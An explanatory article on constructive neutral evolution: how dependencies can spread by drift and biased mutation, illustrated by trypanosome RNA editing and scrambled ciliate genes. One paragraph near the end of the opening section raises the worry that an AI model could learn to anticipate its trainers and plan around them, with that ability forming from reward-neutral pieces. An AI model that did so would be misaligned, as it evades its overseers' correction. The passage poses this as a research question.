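# Constructive neutral evolution: how complexity can build up when no step brings a benefit

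## How a system can grow more complex when no step brings a benefit

Constructive neutral evolution is a proposed explanation for some of the complexity of living things. It holds that a system can come to need more parts through changes that brought no benefit when they spread, and that evolution can then rarely remove those parts. On the usual account, a complicated structure builds up through many small changes, and natural selection favours each one because it leaves its bearers slightly better at surviving and reproducing. Quanta Magazine's *The Surprising Origins of Life's Complexity* (2013) describes this account as the conventional wisdom.

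Many biologists have assumed that every step towards a complex system must bring a benefit. The philosopher of biology Robert Brandon wrote in 1990 that presumably no serious biologist thought chance processes could produce intricate traits that look like adaptations. Stoltzfus (1999), in *On the possibility of constructive neutral evolution*, the paper that gave the theory its name, opens the discussion with that remark and then disagrees with it. Darwin wrote that the theory of natural selection would break down if some complex organ could not have formed by "numerous, successive, slight modifications". This test requires the steps to be small, but not that each one brings a benefit. Lukeš, Archibald and colleagues (2011), in *How a Neutral Evolutionary Ratchet Can Build Cellular Complexity*, accept the test and know of no organ that fails it, but they dispute what drives the modifications.

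### Mutation, selection and luck

A mutation is a change in one individual's DNA, so every mutation starts out rare. In a species whose members carry two copies of each gene, a population of *N* individuals holds 2*N* copies, and a new mutation is in one of them. Its share rises and falls over the generations until the mutation either disappears or reaches fixation, meaning that all 2*N* copies carry it.

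Selection acts on mutations that change fitness, which is roughly the number of offspring a carrier can expect to leave. Positive selection spreads mutations that raise fitness, and purifying selection removes those that lower it. Genetic drift is the random change in a gene variant's share of the population that occurs because some individuals leave more offspring than others for reasons unrelated to their genes. Drift is stronger in small populations, just as the proportion of heads tends to stray further from half in ten coin tosses than in ten thousand.

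The geneticist Motoo Kimura worked out how selection and drift trade off. Kimura (1962), in *On the Probability of Fixation of Mutant Genes in a Population*, gives this approximation for the chance *U* that a single new mutation eventually reaches fixation:

*U* = 2*s* / (1 − e^(−4*Ns*))

Here *N* is the number of reproducing individuals and *s*, the selection coefficient, is the proportional advantage that the mutation confers, or the disadvantage if *s* is negative. As *s* shrinks towards zero, *U* approaches 1/(2*N*), because if no copy of the gene has any advantage, each of the 2*N* copies now in the population is equally likely to be the ancestor of all copies in the distant future.

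A slightly harmful mutation with *s* = −0.00001 leaves its carriers with one fewer offspring in every hundred thousand. In a population of 10,000, 4*Ns* is −0.4 and the formula gives a chance of fixation of about 0.000041, roughly four-fifths of the 0.00005 for a neutral mutation. In a population of a million, 4*Ns* is −40 and the chance falls to about 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁶ of the neutral value. The table also includes a beneficial mutation with *s* = 0.00001.

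| Reproducing population | Harmful (*s* = −0.00001) | Neutral | Beneficial (*s* = +0.00001) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.81 | 1 | 1.21 |
| 1,000,000 | about 10⁻¹⁶ | 1 | 40 |

*Chance of fixation, relative to that of a neutral mutation in the same population.*

In the smaller population it hardly matters whether the mutation helps or harms. Geneticists call a mutation effectively neutral when its selection coefficient is much smaller than one divided by the effective population size. The effective size is the size of an idealised population in which chance would act as strongly as it does in the real one, and it is often well below the head count. The disadvantage in the example is a tenth of 1/10,000, which makes the mutation effectively neutral in the smaller population, but ten times 1/1,000,000, which makes it plainly harmful in the larger one.

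Stoltzfus clarifies the word "neutral", which has caused much confusion. A mutation is neutral if it leaves fitness about the same, even if it changes an enzyme's activity or the shape of an animal's body. A neutral change therefore need not be silent, and the thing it alters can have a function. If neutral changes could not have such effects, the theory would contradict itself, because it concerns changes that rearrange how a cell does its work.

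### Two proteins

Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into shapes, and what a protein can do depends on its shape. Suppose protein A speeds up a reaction that a cell needs. Protein B has a different job elsewhere in the cell, but its shape also happens to make it stick to A. This contact does nothing for the cell. Catherall-Ostler and Dixit (2025), in *The Constructive Neutral Evolution of Behaviour*, use a pair like this to explain the process. They argue that accidental contacts are very common, because the inside of a cell is so crowded that even surfaces that fit each other poorly meet often. They cite estimates that as many as a fifth of the contacts between human proteins may be useless in this way.

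Now a mutation bends A out of shape, so that A on its own could no longer hold the molecule it works on. But B sticks to A and happens to keep it in a working shape, so the reaction runs as before. If B did not stick to A, the reaction would fail and purifying selection would remove the mutation.

At this point selection does not favour the mutation and barely opposes it. The mutation will still most likely disappear, since a neutral mutation in a population of 10,000 has one chance in 20,000 of reaching fixation. But mutations that damage A keep arising, and drift eventually fixes one of them. A neutral mutation that reaches fixation takes about 4*N* generations to do so, or 40,000 in this population (McCandlish and Stoltzfus, 2014, *Modeling Evolution Using the Probability of Fixation*). Every individual then has a version of A that works only with B's help. Any later mutation that eliminates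 B or loosens its accidental binding to A stops the reaction, so purifying selection removes it.

Suppose B restores almost all of A's activity, so that carriers of the mutation leave one fewer offspring in every hundred thousand. By the arithmetic above, the mutation could still spread by luck through a population of 10,000, but it would have practically no chance in a population of a million. The theory therefore predicts that when masking is imperfect, dependencies of this kind will build up mainly in species with small populations.

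The cell is now more complex, even though it contains the same two proteins and does the same work with them, because complexity here means the number of parts, or of interactions between parts, that a system needs to perform the same function. Before the mutation, A's reaction needed only A, but now it needs A, B and the contact between them. By Stoltzfus's test, a part or interaction counts if removing it lowers fitness. Removing B's contact with A would not have lowered fitness before the mutation, but it would afterwards, although B itself has not changed.

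A biologist who later deletes B from a living cell will see the reaction stop and reasonably conclude that B has a function in it. The experiment is sound, but it can't show how B acquired that function, because deleting a B that selection had recruited to improve the reaction could give the same result. Stoltzfus adds that the finished arrangement is an adaptation if the word means a feature that contributes to fitness, but not if it means a feature that selection built.

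### What each ingredient contributes

Stoltzfus described the process in terms of excess capacity, interactions between genes, and bias in which variants arise. *Constructive Neutral Evolution 20 Years Later* (Muñoz-Gómez, Bilolikar and colleagues, 2021) also lists drift and purifying selection, which the original paper relied on but did not discuss at length. Imagining the process without each factor helps show what it does.

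Excess capacity is an ability or part that a system could lose, for now, without harm. B's ability to bind A is an example, and so is a spare copy of a gene. Without excess capacity, the damage to A would be harmful from the start and would not spread. Cells have plenty of it because many of their molecules are not very specific in what they bind. A recent candidate comes from nematode worms, which have a large and varied family of F-box proteins, molecules that attach to other proteins and mark them for destruction. According to *Recurrent evolution of selfishness from an essential tRNA synthetase in Caenorhabditis tropicalis* (2025), some F-box proteins probably happened to bind the toxic products of altered gene copies and clear them away, which allowed the toxic variants to escape purifying selection. The researchers prefer this neutral explanation, though they cannot formally rule out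 an early benefit from the gene copies.

Epistasis means that the effect of one mutation depends on what else is in the genome. Here, the mutation in A stops the reaction when B is absent but is harmless when B is present. Without epistasis, B's presence would not change the mutation's effect, and the spare capacity would never become necessary. The mutation confers no advantage, so it spreads by drift rather than selection.

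Throughout this process, purifying selection removes any damage to A that B does not mask. Once A depends on B, selection also preserves the dependency by removing mutations that break the contact between them. Without purifying selection, both proteins would decay and the reaction would stop working.

None of these is a new force in evolution. Catherall-Ostler and Dixit describe constructive neutral evolution as a phenomenon that predictably results when mutation, drift and purifying selection act on a system with the right spare capacities. The remaining ingredient, biased variation, accounts for the word "constructive".

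### Why the process has a direction

Suppose that the damaged version of A has reached fixation. One sort of mutation might now damage A further in a way that B also masks, which would deepen the dependency. Another might undo the original damage, so that A no longer depends on B. As long as B remains in place, both mutations are neutral, and each new copy of either has the same 1/(2*N*) chance of fixation. Stoltzfus (2012) states in *Constructive neutral evolution* that drift cannot favour one outcome over another. Drift might still occasionally make a system more complex by chance, but it gives no reason to expect a trend.

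A trend comes from the supply of mutations. McCandlish and Stoltzfus review a family of models that calculate the rate of evolutionary change by multiplying two numbers, the rate at which new mutations of some type appear and the chance that each one reaches fixation. If mutations of that type arise at a rate *u* per gene copy per generation, then a population with 2*N* copies produces 2*Nu* of them each generation. For neutral mutations this gives

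rate of change = 2*Nu* × 1/(2*N*) = *u*

A large population produces more neutral mutations, but each has a proportionately smaller chance of spreading to the whole population. Neutral changes therefore accumulate at the mutation rate, whatever the population size. If twenty mutations would deepen A's dependence on B and only one would end it, and all of them arise equally often, the next change is twenty times as likely to deepen the dependence as to end it. Twenty is a made-up figure, but for some real cases, such as the edited genes of trypanosomes and the scrambled genes of ciliates, biologists can estimate the odds from the genes.

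Harmful changes outnumber restoring ones because a protein that works well by itself is an unusual arrangement of amino acids, the product of a long history of selection, and most changes spoil it. Stoltzfus calls this a systemic bias, to separate it from biases in the copying of DNA, such as the tendency of copying enzymes to drop a letter more often than they insert one. Stoltzfus later compared systemic bias to the tangling of power cords behind a desk. The cords have one fully untangled arrangement and an enormous number of tangled ones, so anyone who moves the printer and monitor around without looking underneath will end up with a tangle, whether the moves improve the desk or have no purpose.

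Each damaging mutation also makes A's dependence on B harder to reverse. After one such mutation, a single precise change can make A independent again. After five, A may need five changes, and selection favors none of them while B is masking the damage. This is why Lukeš and colleagues call the process a ratchet. It is a ratchet only in a statistical sense, since reversals can happen. Complexity need not grow in every system. Catherall-Ostler and Dixit note that, by the same reasoning, a system should become simpler if the available mutations mostly remove dependencies.

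The founders of population genetics, including R. A. Fisher and J. B. S. Haldane, raised an old objection to explanations of this type. They reasoned that mutation is too rare to steer evolution because even weak selection easily overcomes it. Stoltzfus replies that this argument applies to mutation as a pressure on variants that are already present. Mutational bias acts earlier, when new variants enter the population, and it can shape the outcome even when selection spreads them. If two types of mutation are equally beneficial and one arises ten times as often, evolution will follow that path ten times as often.

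The reply depends on mutations being rare enough that each one spreads or vanishes before the next appears in the same place. McCandlish and Stoltzfus offer a rule of thumb that 8*N*²*u* should be far below one, where *N* is the population size and *u* is the mutation rate per generation at that site. For a population of 10,000, *u* should be well under about one in a billion. They consider it a major unsolved question how often natural populations come close enough to this condition for the models to describe them well.

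### Damage first or remedy first

Three accounts of how a complex feature arose can describe the same finished system but differ on the order of events. On the adaptive account, positive selection spreads each added part because it improves the system. Component B would have joined component A because A worked better with B attached. On the repair account, a mutation first damages A and lowers fitness, and selection then favours a change in B that compensates for the damage. On the neutral account, B can already compensate for the damage when it occurs, so fitness never drops.

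The bread mould *Neurospora* provides a real example of A and B. Some genes in its mitochondria, which supply the cell with energy, contain introns, stretches that must be cut out of the RNA copy before it can work. Some of these introns cut themselves out, which is the ancestral condition. Others come out only when bound by a protein called CYT-18, which also has a separate job in making proteins. The biochemists Paul Paukstelis and Alan Lambowitz proposed that the introns picked up structural defects and that CYT-18 evolved to compensate for them. Lukeš and colleagues object that this gets the order of events wrong. A defective intron would put its bearers at a serious disadvantage, so it is hard to see how the defect could have spread through the whole population before there was anything to compensate for it.

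Catherall-Ostler and Dixit report that in some species where CYT-18 plays no part in cutting out introns, it still binds to structures that introns have in common. This favours the neutral order, in which the binding came first and the dependence later. We therefore need not suppose that the binding evolved in response to the damage, although the finding does not establish that events in the ancestors of *Neurospora* followed the neutral order.

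The repair account may still hold in some cases, and Muñoz-Gómez and colleagues list ways in which damage could spread before a remedy exists. A temporary change in the environment might hide the harm, as a shortage of oxygen might hide defects in mitochondria. A harmful mutation can also spread along with a beneficial one close to it on the same piece of DNA. Mildly harmful mutations can spread by drift in small populations, as Kimura's formula shows. Each of these routes needs some special circumstance. The neutral account needs a different one, a spare capacity of the right kind in the right place, and its plausibility in each case depends largely on whether there is independent evidence for that capacity.

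Neutral evolution and selection can also combine. A structure that grew by neutral steps may later acquire a use, which biologists call exaptation, and selection can then refine it. Muñoz-Gómez and colleagues give the example of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood of vertebrates. Its subunits may first have joined in pairs with no benefit, but the next step, from pairs to groups of four, immediately brought useful new properties. Selection can also come first, when an adaptation creates spare capacity as a side effect and neutral changes then come to depend on it.

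### Where the idea came from

The first versions of the argument each addressed a single molecular puzzle. In 1990 Lambowitz and Philip Perlman suggested that introns might bind by chance to proteins already in the cell, then lose the ability to cut themselves out and so come to depend on those proteins. This is close to the neutral account that Lambowitz's later work with Paukstelis set aside. In 1993 Patrick Covello and Michael Gray proposed a neutral origin for RNA editing, in which cells alter the letters of an RNA message after copying it from DNA. They drew on an earlier model by Syozo Osawa and Thomas Jukes of how small changes in the genetic code could arise without benefit. In Covello and Gray's model, as the review *RNA editing in the forefront of epitranscriptomics and human health* (2019) describes it, an editing activity appears first, mutations at editable positions then spread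 by drift, and finally selection maintains the activity.

Gray, who supports constructive neutral evolution, conceded in a published review of Jobson and Qiu's paper *Did RNA editing in plant organellar genomes originate under natural selection or through genetic drift?* that the steps are hard to tell apart, since the editing sites and the editing machinery evolved together. Jobson and Qiu answered that the editing activity must have come first, because otherwise selection would almost certainly have wiped out the mutations that editing corrects.

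Stoltzfus's 1999 paper turned Covello and Gray's idea into a general scheme, gave the process its name, and applied it to four cases: RNA editing, the scrambled genes of ciliates, the machinery that removes introns in complex cells, and the survival of duplicated genes. It also added an argument missing from the original model, that bias in the supply of mutations gives the process its direction.

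*Irremediable complexity?* (Gray, Lukeš and colleagues, 2010), a two-page article in *Science*, brought the scheme to a wider audience. It introduced terms that biologists now often use to discuss the subject, including the ratchet and "presuppression", the masking of a harmful change by an excess capacity that existed before it. The title plays on "irreducible complexity", the phrase that opponents of evolution use for systems that stop working when any part is missing. A year later, the same five researchers (Lukeš and colleagues, 2011) argued that biologists who insist on a benefit for every step make themselves easier targets for such critics.

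By 2021 biologists had applied the idea to the ribosome, the cell's skeleton, networks of gene regulation and much else. Muñoz-Gómez and colleagues, who are sympathetic to the idea, judged that most of these proposals remained speculative and the theory largely verbal. Others have doubted that it adds anything to the fact that neutral mutations spread by drift.

A similar question arises about artificial intelligence. Developers train AI models by repeatedly adjusting a very large number of internal settings so that the model's behaviour gets a higher score, called reward. Safety researchers worry that a model could learn to work out how the people who train it will respond to it, and plan around them. If each piece of this ability had to raise the score when it appeared, developers might prevent the ability by making sure that no piece did. That would not be enough if pieces can also appear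 without affecting the score, and the rest of the model can then come to rely on them. Training differs from evolution in obvious ways, including that developers usually adjust one model, while evolution works on a population. Could such an ability still form from pieces that did not raise the score, and then become hard to remove?

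## RNA editing in trypanosome mitochondria and scrambled genes in ciliates

Kirby and Koslowsky (2017) remark in *Mitochondrial dual-coding genes in Trypanosoma brucei* that RNA editing in trypanosomes is always cited in support of constructive neutral evolution, though they argue for a different explanation. Trypanosomes are single-celled parasites. *Trypanosoma brucei*, which causes sleeping sickness, alternates between tsetse flies and the blood of mammals. Each cell has a single mitochondrion, whose DNA forms a network of interlinked rings. According to *Organization of minicircle cassettes and guide RNA genes in Trypanosoma brucei* (2022), 20 to 50 of these are large rings called maxicircles, which carry the genes for 18 proteins. The other 5,000 to 10,000 are small rings called minicircles.

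Twelve of the 18 genes don't encode working proteins as they stand, because they lack most of the Ts they need and have a few extra ones. The cell copies such a gene into an RNA message, then adds and removes uridines (the U letters that RNA has where DNA has T) until the message encodes a working protein. *A mathematical model of kinetoplastid mitochondrial gene scrambling advantage* (Buhrman, van der Gulik and colleagues, 2013) describes an extreme case, the gene *cox3*. The cell inserts 547 uridines into its message and deletes 41, at 223 sites, which more than doubles the message's length. The related parasite *Crithidia fasciculata* makes the same protein after inserting 32 uridines and deleting two.

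*T. brucei* inserts or deletes more than 3,000 uridines across all its edited messages. According to Catherall-Ostler and Dixit, this takes over 1,000 small RNA molecules, called guide RNAs, and 70 proteins, all of which serve only to restore the messages to their ancestral form. Counts of the guides vary by strain and method. Zhao, He and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative mitochondrial genome and transcriptome analyses reveal strain-specific features of RNA editing*, cite about 931 guide genes in one well-studied strain. They add that nearly a quarter of the roughly 1,500 proteins the mitochondrion imports help to produce the 18 proteins it makes for itself.

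A guide RNA has an anchor of 6 to 11 letters at one end that pairs with a matching stretch of the message. The middle of the guide matches the message as it should be after editing, so wherever the message lacks a U, a letter in the guide has no partner. Enzymes cut the message there, add the U and rejoin the ends. One guide covers a block of 30 to 40 letters, and the next can attach only to the sequence the previous one has corrected. A heavily edited message may need more than 40 guides in a row. Kirby and Koslowsky point out that this makes the process fragile, because an early mistake stops all later editing. If the cell edited each of the 223 sites in *cox3* correctly 99% of the time, only about one message in nine would be fully correct.

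### Why the guide came before the damage

Stoltzfus showed in 1999 that the guides used in editing very probably existed before the mistakes they correct. A guide matches the message it edits, so it must have begun as a duplicate of a piece of the gene, which the cell copied into RNA from the opposite strand.

Suppose part of a gene's message is AUGUUCG. In RNA, A pairs with U and G pairs with C, so a guide made from the opposite strand is UACAAGC, with a partner for every letter. If the gene loses a T, the message shortens to AUGUCG. When the guide pairs with it, one of the guide's two adjacent As has no partner, and the editing enzymes insert a U there. But if the gene had lost its T before the duplication, the guide would be UACAGC, which matches the damaged message exactly, so nothing would mark where a U is missing.

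The guide must therefore come from an intact gene. A cell has many maxicircles, so the guide could have come from an intact one when others in the same cell were already damaged. Even then, the guide would have existed before the damage spread to all the maxicircles.

In most proposed cases of constructive neutral evolution, biologists have to argue from related organisms or from plausibility that the spare capacity existed before anything depended on it. In RNA editing, that order follows from how guide RNAs are made. The argument shows that a deletion in a region covered by an existing guide could have been harmless if the editing enzymes were already active, but it doesn't show that the deletion spread by drift.

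### Counting the ways forward and back

Stoltzfus also argued that editing should grow once it has begun. Suppose a guide covers a stretch of message with *n* uridines. The gene could lose the T at any of those *n* positions, and the guide would restore the missing U. Suppose also that the copying enzymes' bias towards dropping letters makes the loss of a T at a given position *r* times as frequent as the insertion of one.

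Once the gene has lost one T, it has one edited site. Any of the other *n* − 1 Ts could be next to go, but only an insertion at one exact position would undo the first loss. The step from one edited site to two is therefore *r*(*n* − 1) times as likely as the step back to none. With *n* = 20 and *r* = 10, that is 190 times. More generally, with *k* sites already edited,

chance of a further edited site / chance of losing one = *r*(*n* − *k*) / *k*

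| Edited sites, of 20 | Deletions ten times as frequent (*r* = 10) | Deletions and insertions equally frequent (*r* = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 190 | 19 |
| 5 | 30 | 3 |
| 10 | 10 | 1 |
| 15 | 3.3 | 0.33 |
| 18 | 1.1 | 0.11 |
| 19 | 0.53 | 0.05 |

*How many times likelier the next change is to add an edited site than to remove one.*

The odds of losing another T rather than regaining one fall as edited sites accumulate, because fewer Ts remain to lose and more of the lost ones could return. With *r* = 10, losses and gains balance at about 18 edited sites out of 20. With *r* = 1, meaning the copying enzymes have no bias, losses and gains balance at ten, so a gene that starts with no edited sites would still move a long way towards editing. At first, the gene tends towards editing mostly because the unedited form is only one of a great many possible arrangements.

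In the long run, each position is edited with probability *r*/(*r* + 1), independently of the others. The number of edited sites therefore follows a binomial distribution, and the chance that no site is edited is (*r* + 1)⁻ⁿ. For *n* = 20 and *r* = 10, this is about 1.5 × 10⁻²¹. Stoltzfus gives a range of 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻²⁴ for *n* between 12 and 24 and *r* between 4 and 10. The formula gives about 10⁻²⁵ for *n* = 24 and *r* = 10, but this error doesn't affect the argument.

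The estimate of ten for *r* is less certain than the algebra. Stoltzfus took it from the ratio of edited to unedited sites in a trypanosome gene, which is valid only if that gene has already reached equilibrium. The count also starts from one edited site. Before any site is edited, the cell can lose the guide without harm, so the gene has to lose its first T before the cell loses the guide. Finally, each new edited site must be almost harmless. This is more plausible for the second site than for the two-hundredth, because errors compound along a message.

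Living trypanosomes provide some support for the neutral account. Kirby and Koslowsky compared the edited genes of *T. brucei* with those of its relative *T. vivax*. Most of the differences in where the two species edit came from Ts gained or lost in the DNA, and editing removed these differences from the finished message. The neutral account depends on masked changes like these, which evidently become fixed in real populations. In six of the edited genes, the *T. brucei* version is almost 10% shorter than the *T. vivax* version, and in the others it is about 2.5% shorter. With only two species, we can't tell how much of the gap comes from losses in *T. brucei* and how much from gains in *T. vivax*.

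Other relatives have lost much of their editing. Biologists generally regard heavy editing as the ancestral condition in this group, some 500 to 700 million years old, yet *Crithidia* edits *cox3* at only 14 sites. Buhrman and colleagues describe how this can happen when an enzyme copies an edited message back into DNA and the copy replaces the original gene. One such event can remove most of a gene's edited sites. The copy needs to match the old gene at both ends to replace it, which would explain why the surviving sites tend to be near the start of the message.

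Stoltzfus's count assumes that sites revert one at a time, so it leaves out this shortcut. How far editing spreads therefore depends on how often these replacements happen, as well as on *n* and *r*. The ratchet can still explain why editing grew, but the odds of 190 to one overstate how hard editing is to reverse.

### Ciliates: genes in the wrong order

Stoltzfus applied the same kind of counting to ciliates, single-celled organisms such as *Paramecium*. A ciliate has two kinds of nucleus. The micronucleus holds the DNA that passes to the next generation and doesn't express its genes. After sexual reproduction, the cell builds a new macronucleus from a copy of that DNA, and this nucleus supplies the messenger RNA the cell needs to live.

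In the micronucleus, stretches of unrelated DNA interrupt the genes. These interruptions seem to descend from transposons, pieces of DNA that insert themselves into new places and duplicate a few letters where they insert. The same short sequence therefore appears at the end of one gene segment and at the start of the next. When the cell builds its macronucleus, it uses these matching sequences to cut out the interruptions and join the segments.

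In some ciliates the segments of many genes are also out of order, and some are reversed. Biologists were puzzled by this because it had no apparent benefit. Stoltzfus argued that the joining system can unscramble genes as a side effect. If an accident flips part of a gene in the micronucleus, the matching sequences still identify which ends belong together, and the macronucleus gets a normal gene. The change is therefore neutral and can spread by drift.

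A gene in *n* segments has *n*! possible orders, and each segment can face either way, which multiplies the total by 2ⁿ. Flipping the whole gene makes no meaningful difference, so the number of distinct arrangements is half that, or 2ⁿ⁻¹ × *n*!. For eight segments this is 128 × 40,320 = 5,160,960, and only one of these arrangements is unscrambled. Stoltzfus notes that a single inversion of neighbouring segments can turn the unscrambled gene into any of 35 scrambled arrangements. Each of those also has 35 possible inversions, only one of which restores the original. If all inversions were equally common, the second one would be 34 times as likely to scramble the gene differently as to repair it.

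These numbers describe where scrambling would end up, not how long it would take. *From germline genome to highly fragmented somatic genome* (2024) gives the share of scrambled genes as about 31% in *Chilodonella uncinata*, 15.6% in *Oxytricha trifallax* and 4.2% in *Euplotes vannus*. Some of the lower figures may be too low, because incomplete genome sequences can hide distant segments. Still, most genes in each of these species are in order. This is partly because genes with one segment can't be scrambled and those with two have only four possible arrangements. The remaining excess of ordered genes suggests that the process is far from equilibrium or that scrambling reduces fitness, but gene counts alone can't distinguish these explanations.

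Inversion may not be the main route to scrambling either. *Comparative genomics reveals insight into the evolutionary origin of massively scrambled genomes* (2022) found that scrambled genes tend to have more paralogues, or copies produced by duplication, than other genes do. In *Chilodonella*, families of scrambled genes have about 2.9 members each, against 1.3 for the rest. In the paper's preferred model, a stretch of DNA is present twice, side by side, and the cell can assemble a working gene from segments of either copy. Mutations then spoil different segments in each, until the cell has to take segments 1, 3 and 5 from one copy and 2, 4 and 6 from the other. Random inversions would seldom produce such a regular pattern. This route still fits the neutral scheme, because the duplicate provides the spare capacity, but the figure of five million arrangements has little relevance to it.

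Scrambling might also have uses. *Exploration of the Germline Genome of the Ciliate Chilodonella uncinata* (2018) reports that in *Chilodonella*, the gene families with the most varied messenger RNAs are rich in scrambled genes, possibly because the cell joins segments from several places in different combinations to make several products. The study could not separate this from the effect of duplication alone. If the benefit is real, it may have come after the scrambling, in which case it would help explain why scrambled genes persist but not how they arose.

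### Editing as repair

The main alternative to the neutral account of trypanosome editing is that damage to the genes came first and editing evolved to compensate. The biologist Thomas Cavalier-Smith suggested a version of this in 1997, in which trypanosomes' free-living ancestors spent long periods without oxygen. Because they did not need their mitochondrial genes for respiration then, selection did not remove mutations from those genes. On his account, when oxygen returned, selection favoured any means of restoring the RNA messages.

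If an ancestor of trypanosomes lived without oxygen for a time, this would avoid the usual objection to the idea that RNA editing evolved to repair harmful mutations. The objection is that selection keeps such mutations too rare for repair to be needed, which Sloan (2025) calls a Catch-22 in *Can transcriptome size and off-target effects explain the contrasting evolution of mitochondrial...*. Buhrman and colleagues think such an ancestor has become more plausible since biologists found relatives of trypanosomes living in oxygen-free basins on the sea floor.

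However, an oxygen-starved ancestor would not be enough, because the guides must still have come from intact genes. If deletions had spread through the population before any guides existed, no intact sequence would have been left to copy. The repair account also fits poorly with where editing occurs. If editing were a defence against mutation, we would expect it in mitochondria that mutate quickly. But Sloan notes that it is widespread in land plants, whose mitochondrial genes mutate slowly, and that high mutation rates in some lineages go with the loss or absence of editing.

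### Editing as insurance

The biochemist Dave Speijer, who later wrote a general critique of constructive neutral evolution, offered a different adaptive account in 2006. In the bloodstream, *T. brucei* gets its energy from sugar and does not need most of its mitochondrial genes, but it will need them again in the fly. During an infection, which can last for months, a parasite that deletes unused DNA can copy itself faster and crowd out the others, but its descendants can't live in a fly, so they die with their host.

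Speijer proposed that editing keeps mutants with large deletions from taking over by scattering information. The guides for one gene lie among pieces of other genes, so a large deletion is likely to remove something the parasite needs at once, and the mutant would die before it could spread.

Buhrman and colleagues, including Speijer, tested the logic with a mathematical model. Each parasite had a ring of about 23,000 DNA letters, 65% of it needed in the current host and 35% needed only in the next. In each generation, a parasite had a one-in-a-million chance of a deletion of random size and position. A deletion was fatal if it touched the part needed in the current host, and it raised the parasite's multiplication rate by half if it removed all of the part not needed there. They calculated how long a population that started with ten billion parasites would take to have none left with a complete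 genome.

With the unused DNA in one block, this took 108 generations. With each part split in two and interleaved, it took 156. At one division every 4.5 hours, the fastest rate cited in mammals, these times are about 20 and 29 days. In a simplified version with more fragments, the time grew almost in proportion to their number. Population size had little effect. With a hundred times more parasites, the times were 119 and 169 generations.

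The model shows that scattering would delay the loss of unused genes, if the assumptions about deletions and growth are roughly right. It doesn't show that selection would spread a mutant with slightly more editing, because all the parasites in each run have the same degree of fragmentation. In a mixed infection, a parasite with scattered genes would still lose out to fast-growing mutants descended from its neighbours. In *Reply to Speijer*, Keeling, Leander and Lukeš (2010) similarly object that the idea requires strong competition between kin and few cheaters. Kirby and Koslowsky describe severe population bottlenecks as the parasite moves from fly to mammal, which would support Speijer's argument by making the parasites in one host close relatives. But bottlenecks also strengthen drift, which supports the neutral account.

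Speijer's supporters can point to patterns that the neutral account doesn't predict. Editing seems to be most extensive in species with complicated life cycles. Two of the heavily edited genes in *T. brucei* encode parts of the ribosome and of the enzyme ATP synthase, which the parasite needs at every stage of its life cycle, so their scattered guides would be well placed to protect other DNA. But few lineages have been compared, and *T. brucei* has both a complicated life cycle and repeated bottlenecks, so the correlation doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

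Laboratory strains confirm the danger that Speijer identified and suggest that scattering does not fully prevent it. Buhrman and colleagues cite a 1981 experiment in which researchers passed *T. brucei* rapidly through 77 mice, for at least 600 generations. The parasites lost the ability to infect flies. They had no large deletions, as one would expect if scattering made them fatal, but they still lost unused functions through smaller mutations.

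Scattering also creates a new way to lose genes, because a parasite that loses every minicircle carrying an essential guide can no longer finish the corresponding message. *Comparison of the Mitochondrial Genomes and Steady State Transcriptomes of Two Strains* (2015) reports 114 guides from minicircles in one strain of *Leishmania tarentolae*, a relative of the trypanosomes. It reports only about 24 in another strain, long kept in the laboratory, which no longer edits the messages of several genes for respiration. Zhao and colleagues likewise found fewer kinds of minicircle in a *T. brucei* strain grown in laboratories for decades than in one that can still develop into the fly stage. Once the organism no longer needs the protein that a guide helps produce, selection stops preserving the guide, and the whole arrangement can decay.

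Kirby and Koslowsky suggest another way that editing could protect genes. They found that the cell can edit the start of some messages in more than one way, which shifts the reading frame, the grouping of letters into threes that determines which protein results. As many as six genes might encode two proteins each. If the parasite needed one of the two proteins in the bloodstream, selection would protect the other from small mutations as well as large deletions. Their evidence is the alternative guides and messages, along with an unusual pattern of mutations in the six genes. The functions of the second proteins are still speculative, and in most related species stop signals interrupt the alternative reading frame.

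Editing must already exist before it can bring any such benefit. Keeling and colleagues make this point against Speijer, whose model covers the expansion of editing in some lineages but not its origin. Buhrman and colleagues allow that the neutral model could explain a few limited instances of editing, and suggest that chance events in small founding populations may have established the first ones, but they doubt that drift could produce hundreds of guides quickly. Keeling and colleagues reply that once the machinery exists, expansion needs only new guides, mutation and drift. The dispute is largely about how fast editing could expand, which depends on how readily new guides appear, and neither side has measured that. The evidence on both sides is compatible with a mixed history, in which editing began neutrally and selection favored some of its later growth.

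### Why mitochondria and not nuclei

Editing of this kind has not spread among the thousands of genes in the nucleus, as it should have if masking and biased mutation were enough. Sloan reports that 98% of the edits that affect proteins in the mitochondria of the plant *Arabidopsis thaliana* restore the ancestral sequence, while more than 94% of edits in messenger RNAs from the nuclear genes of several animals and a fungus introduce a new sequence. Restorative editing has evolved separately in the mitochondria of many groups, including land plants, slime moulds, some sponges and the trypanosomes.

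Sloan's explanation is that editing enzymes sometimes act on the wrong target, and a nucleus contains far more wrong targets than a mitochondrion, which has at most a few dozen genes. If an enzyme had the same small chance of wrongly editing any stretch of sequence, *Arabidopsis* would have roughly a thousand times as many errors in its nuclear messenger RNAs as in its mitochondrial ones.

Experiments with two editing proteins from a moss support this. In the moss's own mitochondria, the two proteins precisely edit three sites between them. When researchers put them into the bacterium *E. coli*, they also edited about 100 off-target sites. The number of off-target sites was about 1,000 in human cells and in the cytosol of moss cells, where the nuclear messages are. The proteins still edited their proper targets when researchers supplied those. They convert C to U and find their sites without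 guide RNAs, so the experiments are only an analogy for editing in trypanosomes.

Sloan uses the order of events in the neutral account to explain why nuclear editing did not simply evolve to be more accurate, as intron removal has. The editing activity has to be present, without doing much harm, for long enough that mutations whose effects it corrects can drift to fixation. An inaccurate activity might last that long in a mitochondrion, but in a nucleus it would damage so many messages that selection would remove it before anything came to depend on it. This explains why mitochondria can evolve restorative editing, but Sloan grants that a low risk of error does not by itself explain why they have done so so often.

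### The enzymes

The largest gap in the neutral account is where the editing enzymes came from. Guide RNAs do nothing without enzymes that can act on a mismatch, so the enzymes must have existed before the first edited site. Trypanosome editing needs four activities: unwinding RNA, cutting it, adding uridines to a cut end and joining the pieces. Stoltzfus points out that all four are common in other cells and suggests that some may already have worked together. Mitochondria often copy their DNA into long RNAs that they must cut into separate messages, and an ancestral trypanosome might have used small RNAs to direct the cuts. If one of these small RNAs paired by chance with a damaged message, it could have brought the same enzymes to a site where a uridine was missing.

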